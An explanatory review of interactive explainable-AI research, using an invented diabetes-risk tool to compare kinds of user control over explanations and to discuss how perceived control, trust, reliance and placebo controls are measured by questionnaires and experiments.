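# User control over AI explanations: what people want to adjust and whether it changes trust

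## What a user can control in an AI explanation

Explainable AI research looks for ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Someone whose bank turned down a loan may want to know what counted against them, and a doctor may want to know why a program flagged one patient and not another. Most methods produce a static explanation, which is a fixed chart, picture or piece of text that the user cannot change or question. Users can expand, filter, change or question an interactive explanation. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for interactive explanation software, defines an explanation as interactive when the user's actions can change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests.

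Users benefit from interactive explanations because one fixed display will rarely suit every person and purpose. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) points out that a medical student and a patient need very different accounts of the same disease. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) cites five purposes for explanations: debugging a model, judging what it is capable of, making a decision, contesting an outcome, and auditing for legal or ethical compliance. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposed letting users follow up on a first explanation, for instance by asking for more detail about women over 50 only, or by asking for the smallest change to the inputs that would change the output.

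Systems differ a great deal in what they let people adjust, and the differences are easiest to see on a single tool.

### One risk estimate, three explanations

In this invented example, a program estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. A nurse enters the details of a 58-year-old woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 31 and raised blood glucose, and the program estimates her risk at 34%. The clinic counts 30% and above as high risk, so the program recommends a prevention course. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) describes a real dashboard of this sort that researchers have built and tested.

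A feature attribution explains the 34% by giving each input a share of it. SHAP, a common method, starts from the average prediction and adds or subtracts a contribution for each input to reach this patient's figure. If the average is 12%, blood glucose might add 11 percentage points, BMI 6, age 5 and family history 3, while regular exercise subtracts 3, for a total of 34%.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have led to a different output. If the patient's BMI had been 28, her estimate would have fallen below 30% and the program would not have recommended the course. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations of this form for automated decisions under European data protection law. The counterfactual describes how the program would respond to a different BMI, but not whether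 losing the weight would medically protect this woman.

An example-based explanation shows similar cases. The nurse might see the 20 past patients whose records most resemble the current patient's, and learn that seven of them later developed diabetes.

### Adjusting the explanation

Presentation control lets a user choose how an explanation appears. The nurse's screen might open with a single line, "high risk, mainly because of blood glucose", and expand on a click into the full list of contributions. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) describes a prototype built around such choices and separates an explanation's content from its format. Users can switch among four explanation methods, see the result as text, a rule, a table or a chart, and pick a view meant for one of five audiences, from developers to the people a decision affects.

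Users who control how much of an explanation they see can keep the amount of information manageable. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a program that identifies birds in photographs. One version had a slider that hid or revealed parts of the explanation by importance, and 12 participants said it made the explanations less overwhelming. However, participants rated their understanding of the model no higher with the slider than with a static display.

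Users can miss problems in the parts of an explanation they have hidden. *Selective Explanations* (2023) defends selection on the ground that people do it whenever they explain things to each other, since the full chain of causes is often too large to take in. That is reasonable, but a nurse who reads only the one-line summary will not notice when the third item on the list is an age of 85 entered for a patient of 58.

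Generation control goes further and changes the settings from which the program computes the explanation. Counterfactuals show this best, because the program finds them by searching and the user can restrict the search. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, used a search that heavily penalises any candidate that fails to flip the prediction. Among the rest it prefers the candidate closest to the real case, with distance measured as

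distance = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| / spanᵢ

where xᵢ is the patient's actual value on feature i, xᵢ′ is the value in the candidate, spanᵢ is the range of that feature, and wᵢ is a weight that makes the feature costlier or cheaper to change.

Suppose two changes would each bring the patient under 30%: being 52 instead of 58, or having a BMI of 28 instead of 31. If age ranges over 60 years, BMI ranges over 25 points, and every weight is 1, the change in age has a distance of 6/60, or 0.10, and the change in BMI has a distance of 3/25, or 0.12. The search picks the change in age because its distance is smaller, but the patient can't become six years younger. If the nurse forbids changes to age, the program returns the BMI of 28, which the patient can try to reach.

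Several tools let users restrict how features may change in an explanation. The software package in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) lets a user allow each feature to move both ways, only up, only down, or not at all. *ElliCE* (2026) can also keep a feature within a chosen range. With *ReasonX* (2026), a user can add a constraint, look at the result, and then remove the constraint.

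However, the restriction can also hide information about the model. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* notes that telling a bank's older clients to "grow younger" is useless advice but an interesting finding, because it reveals age bias in the credit model. The nurse who freezes age gets better advice but loses that clue. Her patient's estimate is still 34%, and age still contributes 5 points.

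Strict settings can also prevent the search from finding any counterfactual. In the same work's demonstration, freezing one of the two features kept the search from reaching the target outcome. Kölmel and colleagues' interface shows an error message in such cases. A counterfactual can also satisfy every setting and still be absurd. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), which introduced a widely used method called DiCE, warns that a program that changes each feature independently may suggest getting a higher degree while becoming younger. Similarly, a diabetes tool could propose a much lower BMI with the same waist measurement.

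Control also takes effort. In another version of the bird study, participants could edit the photograph itself and watch the explanation change. Six menus with two options each made 64 possible birds, which half of the participants found overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one feature at a time, putting each back before trying the next. But some used the edits to clear up things that had confused them in the static version.

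Labarta and colleagues point out that an interface can offer only what the underlying system can compute, retrieve and keep track of. They cite research that puts the limit for a response at about one second, after which the wait interrupts the user's train of thought. Expanding a summary easily fits within that limit, but a new search for counterfactuals may take longer.

### Adjusting the model or the decision

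Model control, which many researchers call steering, changes the program that makes the predictions. Suppose the nurse looks through the 20 similar patients and notices that several come from one clinic, where staff recorded glucose readings taken after breakfast as fasting values. She reports the error, and the hospital's data team removes the faulty records and retrains the program. The patient's estimate drops from 34% to 28%, and the program no longer recommends the course. Retraining may also change other patients' estimates, including those of patients the nurse has never met.

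Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that users can give a model feedback once they understand it. This feedback may be corrected labels in the training data or, in one medical system listed in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), constraints on the explanations the system puts into words. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz (2021) distinguish interaction as dialogue, in which the user explores and asks questions without changing the AI's behaviour, from interaction as control, in which the user changes the model or its data until the model behaves as desired.

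With most explanation methods, editing the explanation doesn't change the model, because the explanation is computed from an existing model. For example, deleting the bar for age from a SHAP chart doesn't change how the model uses age. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) discusses models that work differently. They classify a picture by comparing its parts with learned examples, and those comparisons are both the explanation and the reasoning, so a user who suppresses an example changes both.

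A user with this much control can improve a model or damage it. The nurse might ask the data team to delete records that look odd to her but are accurate. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* recommends checking whether accuracy and explanation quality improve after people intervene, which seems like a minimum requirement. There is also less research on this kind of control than on the others. According to the review *From explainable to interactive AI* (2024), most of the literature is about explaining how AI systems operate, some of it covers letting users contest decisions, and studies often overlook letting users adapt the AI itself.

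Decision control lets the user adjust or override the model's recommendation without changing the model. For example, a nurse may know that a patient was taking steroid tablets, which raise blood glucose, when their blood was taken. The program has no field for steroids, so the nurse marks the patient as moderate risk and orders a new test. Overrides let users apply knowledge that the model lacks, and they keep responsibility with a person.

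They also let a confident person overrule a correct estimate. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) proposes letting users accept, reject or modify every suggestion, but acknowledges that they cannot make informed corrections if the explanations are inadequate. The framework also feeds users' actions back into the system as a learning signal. In a clinic that did this, the nurse's override would gradually change the model, and she might not know it.

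This section concerns controllability, meaning what an interface lets the user change. Perceived control is the user's sense of having influence, which a designer can produce without giving the user real control. Adenuga (2024), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, cites an earlier experiment in which illusory control brought benefits similar to those of real control, including greater satisfaction. Adenuga suggests that illusory control may be useful where little is at stake, as in training environments. A slider that does nothing would be inappropriate in a diabetes clinic. The finding also complicates any study that treats people's reports of feeling in control as evidence about the controls.

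### Selecting, mutating and holding a dialogue

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 studies that tested interactive explanations on people, and grouped the techniques by their role in how people come to understand something. A selective explanation lets the user choose what to look at, a mutable one changes with the user's settings or inputs, and a dialogic one answers questions.

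Selecting corresponds closely to presentation control. When the nurse expands the summary, she is picking from material that the program has already prepared. Mutating corresponds to generation control, and Kölmel and colleagues use the word to mean weighting features or excluding them from the search. Dialogue can involve either kind of control, and the wording of a request is a poor guide to which. If the nurse types "what else counted?", the program shows more of the same attribution, but if she types "what if she can't lose weight?", it has to generate a new counterfactual under a new constraint.

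Model control and decision control don't clearly fit the scheme, which classifies ways of understanding a system, not what people then do about it. The boundaries between its categories are also slightly unclear. Sliders that change a patient's inputs to show a new prediction seem to be mutation, but Chromik and Butz classify a very similar interface, for university admissions, as dialogue.

Across the 48 studies, Bertrand and colleagues found that interactive explanations improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of person and AI, but took longer to use. Results on mental effort and overconfidence were mixed.

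### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Whether control "works" depends on which outcome researchers measure, and three outcomes are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, whether the user follows the system's advice or rejects it. Acceptance is willingness to use the system, or actual use of it.

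Suppose a nurse receives 100 yes-or-no recommendations about the prevention course from the diabetes program, and 80 are right. She trusts the program completely and follows all 100, so she relies on it wrongly 20 times. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on automatic systems automation bias. A more sceptical colleague follows 70 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. He makes 85 correct decisions to her 80, but would probably score lower on a trust questionnaire.

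Scepticism alone would not have helped him. He followed 75 recommendations. If he had picked those 75 at random, he would on average have followed 60 correct recommendations and rejected only 5 wrong ones, for 65 correct decisions. Reliance is appropriate when the user can tell good advice from bad, and counting how often people agree with the program cannot measure that ability.

A good explanation may therefore justifiably lower trust. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that a user can reasonably trust a system on the tasks it was trained for while distrusting it on others. An accurate explanation can supply reasons for that distrust. For example, the counterfactual advice that the patient be younger would give a careful nurse reason to look harder at the program's estimates for older people.

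Acceptance can differ from both. A nurse may think highly of the program but never open it because it takes four minutes and her appointments last ten. A hospital that requires staff to run it on every patient will record full use, whatever they think of it.

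## Why control might raise trust, and why it might not

Designers who add controls to an explanation usually expect users to feel more in control, and therefore to trust the program more and use it more, but any of these steps can fail.

Suppose the nurse can now choose which features the counterfactual search may change. She will feel in control only if she notices the settings, understands them and believes they have an effect. If people with the settings report no more control than people without them, a greater sense of control can't explain any change in trust.

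The claim that feeling in control leads users to trust a program assumes that they credit the program for the feeling, but they might credit themselves. A nurse who gets sensible advice only after forbidding changes to age could conclude that she is good at handling a silly program. An experiment in which perceived control rose but trust did not would be evidence against this link. A correlation between the two would not establish it, because people who already trust a program may be more willing to say they feel in control of it.

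The last step, from trust to use, has the most research behind it. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews work in which trust in automation shapes what people intend to do and then what they do. People who trust a system too little may refuse to use it, as in algorithm aversion. Letting them modify a forecast may reduce that aversion. But the nurse could trust the program more and still not use it more, if there is no time for it.

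People could also use a system more without feeling any differently about it. For example, a nurse may open a program more often simply because adjusting its settings gets her better advice.

### Arguments that control builds trust

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, gives a reason to value control for its own sake. In a 2000 article, Ryan and Deci named three basic psychological needs that support motivation and well-being when they are met: competence, relatedness (connection to other people) and autonomy. By autonomy they mean acting in a way one endorses, which is different from acting alone or having many options. A patient who willingly takes her doctor's advice is autonomous in this sense.

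The theory therefore supports some controls much better than others. A nurse who must pick a reason from a menu before she can override a recommendation may feel less autonomous, even though she has gained a control. Linking autonomy to trust also requires an extra assumption, because the theory is mainly about people's motivation, not their opinion of a tool. *Is it a sense of autonomy, control, or attachment* tested a related question in two studies of video games in which players customised their characters. It compared feelings of autonomy, control and attachment to the character as explanations for the effects on enjoyment, and autonomy and control were consistently strong. These results may not carry over to trust in a risk estimate, which is quite different from enjoyment of a game.

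A different argument, from research on procedural justice, is that people accept a decision more readily if they had a say in how it was made. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's book *Procedural Justice* (1975) reports experiments with simulated legal disputes. Participants, losers as well as winners, judged a procedure fairer when the disputing parties controlled how evidence was presented. Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the process, such as what evidence the judge hears, from control over the decision itself.

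They thought people wanted process control because it helps to produce a fair result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found in 1990 that this could not be the only reason. In their experiment, students worked to a target that an experimenter set. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke too late to affect the target still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke.

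The argument fits some users of AI explanations better than others. A loan applicant who can correct her records resembles a party to a dispute. The nurse does not, since the program isn't evaluating her, and it's less obvious why having a say should make her think its estimates are more dependable. Fairness also differs from dependability, so an applicant may consider a lender's procedure fair and still think its credit model is poor.

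S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, developed an account of control specifically for interactive technology. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) describes how four kinds of features, including agency, affect a technology's credibility. A companion chapter, *Self as source* (2008), applies the idea to customisation, where people who shape what they see come to experience themselves as its source. *Rise of Machine Agency* (Sundar, 2020) extends the approach to AI, where the user's agency may compete with the machine's.

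Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence* describes the 2020 framework's two routes to trust. Cues are surface signs, such as a human-like voice or a line explaining why a film was recommended, that trigger mental shortcuts. Actions build trust through collaboration between the person and the system. A slider could plausibly work by either route. The nurse might see the slider as a sign that the program is open and well made, even if she never touches it, or she might come to trust the program by working with it.

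Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, tested the action route with 676 people, who saw decisions about whether posts contained hate speech or suicidal thoughts. The experiment varied whether the moderator was an AI, a human or both, and whether participants got no explanation, an explanation, or an explanation plus the chance to give feedback to the algorithm. Being able to give feedback raised trust by increasing users' sense of agency. This directly supports the middle of the chain, but researchers can only randomly assign the feedback option, not the feeling of agency, so something else that the option changed might account for part of the result.

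One possible explanation is identity, meaning a personal connection with the interface. In an experiment with 145 people, Wang and Sundar found that customising an interface increased both the sense of identity and the sense of control. Marathe and Sundar (2011), in *What drives customization*, asked which of the two matters more for use. If trust depends mostly on identity, letting the nurse choose the colours of her dashboard might earn as much trust as letting her set the counterfactual search.

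### Arguments that it costs attention or misleads

Cognitive load theory starts from the fact that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. John Sweller argued in 1988 that students searching for a solution to a problem may use so much of their mental capacity on the search that they learn little about that type of problem. Later versions of the theory distinguish the difficulty of the material from extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented. Settings and menus can add extraneous load, because while the nurse works out which features to freeze, she isn't thinking about the patient.

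However, the theory doesn't imply that control is always a burden. A control that hides irrelevant material can remove more load than it adds, and half the participants in the bird study seemed to experience this with the importance slider. The net effect should be worst for a beginner with a crowded screen and a ten-minute appointment. Sundar accepts a version of this point too. In Penn State's account, a smart speaker that keeps asking questions destroys the convenience people wanted from it.

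*Depleted egos and affirmed selves* proposed that customisation has another drawback, because making many choices drains self-control, although expressing one's identity might restore it. Ego depletion, the idea behind this claim, has held up poorly in large replication attempts, so the argument from attention is safer.

Controls could also lead users to overestimate their own understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots.

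Part of Rozenblit and Keil's explanation was that people confuse seeing a device's parts with knowing how the parts work together. An interactive explanation shows many parts. After moving every slider, the nurse may feel that she knows how the program reaches its estimates, and may trust it for that reason, until a colleague asks her to predict its estimate for a new patient and she can't. Exploring could also correct this mistake. If she lowers the BMI expecting the risk to fall and it barely moves, she learns that she was wrong about how much BMI affects the estimate. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments cannot settle which outcome is more common, but they show why a user's rating of her own understanding is poor evidence of how well she understands.

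### Controls that change nothing

The more serious worry is that people might respond to the feeling of control whether or not they have any. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) gave the classic evidence, arguing that features of skilled activities, such as choice, familiarity, competition and involvement, make people overconfident in games of pure chance.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) summarises Langer's best-known experiment, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven chose their own ticket, and 26 took one that the experimenter gave them. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In another of her experiments, some people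 learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others all at once. When Langer offered to exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds, 64% of the first group kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the second.

These results are less solid than their fame suggests. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that a worker might ask a high price for his ticket because he likes the player on it, or because he would hate to see it win after selling it, without believing it is more likely to win. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to succeed. In one dice lottery, participants who chose rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and those who didn't rated theirs at 5.45. Making the odds ambiguous did not produce the effect.

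When choosers seemed overconfident, they had usually been overconfident before choosing. For example, someone who believes the middle box is lucky will pick it if allowed to, and will then rate their own box highly. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people and three equally likely boxes. They found that 22.0% of people gave unequal odds after choosing a box, compared with 22.2% after receiving one at random.

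So choosing probably won't, by itself, convince a nurse that a program is more accurate. But a false sense of control can still affect how people feel. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which panic disorder patients breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly lowered the carbon dioxide level reported less anxiety and fewer panic symptoms, even though the dial did nothing.

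Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *The illusion of control*, studied the same question in software through an interview study and an online study of social media feeds. Some participants had a working control, and others had a placebo that looked real but sorted the feed at random. People were more satisfied when they had a control, whether or not it worked. A placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, users often blamed themselves. This is a concern for medical software, because a nurse who blames her own settings for a strange result is unlikely to report a fault in the program.

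Some of the same researchers later found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with no setting, a working popularity slider, a placebo slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. One possible reason is that the placebo in the original study was useful, because that study showed only ten posts at a time and moving even a random slider let people see more.

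Only about 30% of the people given a slider used it, and the small gains appeared among them. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, a factor of 1.5. The estimated factor for the working slider was 1.3, and both estimates were uncertain enough to allow for almost no effect. There was no sign that people felt more in control when the slider worked. Hsu and colleagues think expectations explain the gains, because people who expect a slider to help will use it and then see improvement. But as with the lucky box, people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed.

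In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, people who had a slider and ignored it felt more in control than people without one, but were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" can mean either "I could have changed this" or "I did change this". Neither their work nor the 2018 study measured trust, so there is better evidence that people's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have than that sham controls produce unearned trust.

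### What each account predicts

The accounts overlap, and several could be true at once, but they differ on what should happen in an experiment.

| Account | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Working controls improve people's results, and use follows; placebos do little | Placebos raise use as much as working controls |
| Autonomy | Trust rises when people can make choices they care about, even with no new information | People feel more autonomous but trust the program no more |
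| Procedural justice | A say makes decisions seem fairer, even to people who lose by them | Only people who get the result they wanted respond |
| Sundar's agency account | Acting on the system raises felt agency, and trust rises with it | Trust rises while felt agency stays the same |
| Cognitive load | Extra controls cost time and accuracy, above all in hard or hurried tasks | Hurried beginners do as well with many controls as with few |
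| Illusion of explanatory depth | Confidence rises more than scores on a test of understanding | Confidence and scores rise together |
| Expectations | Working controls and placebos raise ratings about equally, among people who use them | Working controls do clearly better, or unused controls do just as well |

To separate these effects from the benefit of extra information, an experiment needs informational parity, meaning that every group can obtain the same information and the groups differ only in their control over the explanation. In her lottery, Langer paired each ticket she handed out with one that another worker had chosen. A researcher could similarly let one nurse configure an explanation and then show the result to a colleague as a static display. If the first nurse trusted the program more than her colleague did, the reason could not be that she had seen more information. It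 might still be that the explanation suited her, since her colleague did not choose it and may not have wanted it.

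## How perceived control and trust are measured

Testing these predictions requires measuring how much control people feel they have, how much they trust the program and what they do with its advice. Researchers have put much more work into measuring trust than control. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and noted that most papers on evaluating explanations focus on understanding, trust and performance.

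Frameworks for evaluating explanations differ on whether to include user control. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) uses the example of a program that predicts whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. For this kind of decision support, it lists controllability, trust and understanding as the three most relevant properties. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework demonstrated on medical images, assesses consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, but not control.

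### Questionnaires about explanations

Most of these questionnaires consist of short statements, called items. People rate how much they agree with each one, often from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, introduced the ten-item System Causability Scale. They modelled it on the System Usability Scale, a quick test of interfaces that John Brooke created in 1986. "Causability" is their term for how well an explanation gives its user a causal understanding. Most items concern comprehension, such as whether the explanations made sense in the context of the person's work. One item concerns control: "I could change the level of detail on demand."

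That item covers only presentation control. The nurse could strongly agree with it even if she couldn't freeze age in the counterfactual search, correct a record or override a recommendation. It also concerns what she could do, not whether she felt she had any influence. She might expand and collapse the list of contributions and still feel that she couldn't affect the program's advice.

The total score shows almost nothing about how the item was rated. In the published example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital used the scale to rate the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from age, cholesterol, blood pressure and a few other inputs. The doctor's ratings were 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 5, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 43 out of a possible 50, or a score of 0.86.

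The doctor gave the control item a 5. If the doctor had been unable to change the level of detail and had given it a 1, the sum would have been 39 and the score 0.78, which still looks good. No single item can change the score by more than 0.08. Rating four other items one point lower would also have produced 0.78, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether the user couldn't adjust the detail or found the explanations slightly less clear.

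The example also had only one rater, so it cannot show how much ratings differ between people. Holzinger and colleagues also caution that adding up ratings treats all the steps between answers as equal, when the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not be the same size as the step from "neutral" to "agree". Researchers who use the scale to study control should at least report the control item separately.

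The item has also been hard to word. For an Italian version of the scale, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, asked 15 experts to judge each item. The control item got the top score for necessity, but its score for simplicity, clarity and relevance was 0.60, the lowest of the nine items retained. The experts apparently thought the item was necessary but poorly worded. In the new Italian wording, the respondent could, roughly, adjust the level of detail to suit the requests received. This may be worse, because it could describe a doctor who tailors an explanation to a patient's questions.

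### How the control item dropped out of a newer scale

In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) set out to measure a whole exchange in which a user asks several questions and receives several explanations. Older scales had neglected such exchanges. A scale of this kind seems a natural place for items about control.

They began with 33 items from existing questionnaires, including all ten from the System Causability Scale, and wrote seven more about interaction. They then removed duplicates and merged similar items, reducing the 40 to 32. The control item remained, reworded as "I could adjust the level of detail on demand", alongside a similar item about requesting more detail.

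Thirteen experts in explainable AI then rated how relevant each item was. Wijekoon and colleagues kept the 18 items that more than 75% of the experts considered relevant. They dropped both items about changing or requesting detail, so at most nine of the 13 experts can have considered the control item relevant.

The final scale has one item on whether the information was sufficiently detailed and another on whether it was personalised to the user's role, but no item covers whether the user could change anything. A static explanation could get full marks on both items if its designer guessed the nurse's needs correctly. That may be reasonable for a scale of overall quality, since a nurse who already has the explanation she wants may not care whether she could alter it. But a high score is not evidence that users had control or felt they did.

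The scale did well in its main test. In all, 238 people judged video examples of explanations, some good and some deliberately poor, from a chatbot that recommends university courses or a website that processes welfare applications. Average totals were about 71 out of 90 for the good examples and 58 for the poor ones. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely the answers to different items rise and fall together, was 0.956. For a scale with M items, it is

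alpha = M / (M − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

If the items varied independently, the variance of the total score would equal the sum of the items' variances, and alpha would be 0. Alpha gets closer to 1 as the items become more strongly correlated.

An alpha of 0.956 is very high, but alpha describes only the items in the scale and can't show that a topic is missing. An item about control might have lowered alpha, because people can be satisfied with an explanation they can't change. The test also couldn't show whether the scale detects differences in control, because people watching a video can't adjust the explanation in it.

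### Satisfaction is not control

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues also has no item on control. Wijekoon and colleagues took eight of their initial items from it. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses seven items worded very similarly to Hoffman's. Participants rate, for example, whether an explanation has sufficient detail, seems complete and is useful to their goals.

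The study credits these items to work by Meike Nauta and colleagues. Nauta and Christin Seifert's list of twelve properties of a good explanation includes controllability, meaning how much a user can interact with and control the explanation, but none of the seven items covers it.

The "sufficient detail" item is the most likely to mislead. A nurse who chose a one-line summary and a nurse whose program offers only that summary could both agree that the detail was sufficient. If a new version of the program shows more information and also lets users hide it, either change could explain a higher rating.

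Some questionnaires also include trust in their measure of the explanation. In *Assessing AI Explainability*, Kibria, Kucirka and Mostafa (2025) developed a 13-item System Explainability Scale and tested it with 20 clinicians, who used a tool that predicts the risk of postpartum depression. The scale's three dimensions are understandability, trust and usability. The XEQ scale also has an item on whether the experience helped the user build trust. Researchers would learn little from finding that scores on either scale rise with trust, because the scores already include it.

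### Questionnaires about control

Researchers studying recommender systems, which suggest things like films or products, have asked about control more directly. Pearl Pu, Li Chen and Rong Hu's ResQue questionnaire (2011) has separate items on whether the recommender lets users say what they like and dislike, and on whether users feel in control of telling it what they want. This separation is useful because a person can know that a setting exists and still feel that it makes no difference.

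An equivalent pair for the diabetes program might be "I could choose which features the advice was allowed to change" and "I could influence the advice I received". Both use "could", which avoids the ambiguity that Hsu and colleagues noticed in "I felt in control".

Control and autonomy also need separate questions. In *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026) developed separate scales for perceived loss of autonomy and perceived loss of personal control, which they argue earlier research had conflated. They used the scales in surveys about technologies that take over a whole task. Loss of personal control was more influential for self-driving cars, while loss of autonomy stood out for AI that shops on a person's behalf, a task that people may find meaningful in itself.

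Adjusting explanation settings is a much smaller matter than handing over the driving, so these results may not transfer, but the distinction between control and autonomy probably does. For example, a nurse who can override any recommendation but has to justify each override to her manager might report high control and little autonomy.

None of these questionnaires measures how much control people want. The TechTra scales measure transparency, but their method could be adapted to do this. In *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) use the same ten items in two versions, one for rating how transparent a product seems and the other for how transparent it should be. The items cover topics such as how the product works, what personal data it uses and what it will do next. None is about changing anything, and the item closest to control is about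 knowing how to use the product.

In the first study, 191 people rated a washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. They found the chatbot the least transparent and wanted the most transparency from it. Across individuals, however, how transparent a person found the products was almost unrelated to how much transparency that person wanted, with a correlation of −0.09.

The same could easily be true of control. Two nurses may both have no settings to adjust, but one wants some and the other is glad to have none. Both would score low on a questionnaire that measures only felt control, yet only the first is likely to trust the program more when settings are added. However, four of the 23 design professionals who evaluated TechTra had doubts about its questions on needs, for instance because users may not know what they need.

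### Trust and distrust

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000, for automated systems in general. People rate 12 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven items express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". None mentions control, which makes the questionnaire better suited to testing whether control affects trust.

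Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 items into one trust score.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested whether trust and distrust in AI form a single dimension. Each of their 1,485 participants watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one behaving well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the bad chatbot gave answers such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A single dimension did not fit the participants' ratings. Two related dimensions, trust and distrust, fitted much better, although one of the three main measures of fit still missed its usual target.

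Scharowski and colleagues therefore strongly advise against combining the trust and distrust items into a single score. Suppose a nurse who has never used the diabetes program rates every item 2 because she has no reason to trust or distrust it. Reversing her five distrust ratings turns them into 6s, so her average is (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12, or 3.67. A second nurse knows the program well. She relies on it for middle-aged patients but is very wary of it for older ones, so she averages 5 on the trust items and 6.2 on the distrust items. Her score is also 3.67, although she may have found a real fault in the program and the first nurse just needs experience with it.

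The two dimensions may simply reflect how the items are worded. All the distrust items are negative statements, and people sometimes answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that there are still good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two dimensions but still averaged all 12 items into a single score. Their participants read about AI systems that had performed well or badly, or had acted with or without integrity. The score was clearly higher for the better systems, and it predicted whether people said they would use them.

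The two teams disagree less than it seems, because researchers can use a total score to tell a good system from a bad one even if they can't use it to explain why someone's score is middling. The separate scores are better for research on control. A nurse who adjusts the counterfactual search and discovers how heavily the program weighs age may become more wary of the program without losing confidence in the rest of it, and a total would show this only as less trust.

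McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version, in which people rate how confident they are in the AI, how reliable it is and how much they can trust it. It is short enough to use after every patient, so it could show whether a nurse's trust changes as they learn to use the controls. But all three items come from the trust part of the questionnaire, so it can't measure distrust separately.

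### Measuring what people do

To measure reliance, researchers need cases with known answers. In a study of the diabetes program, they could use patient records from ten years ago, since they can now check who developed the disease, and include some cases in which the program's advice was wrong.

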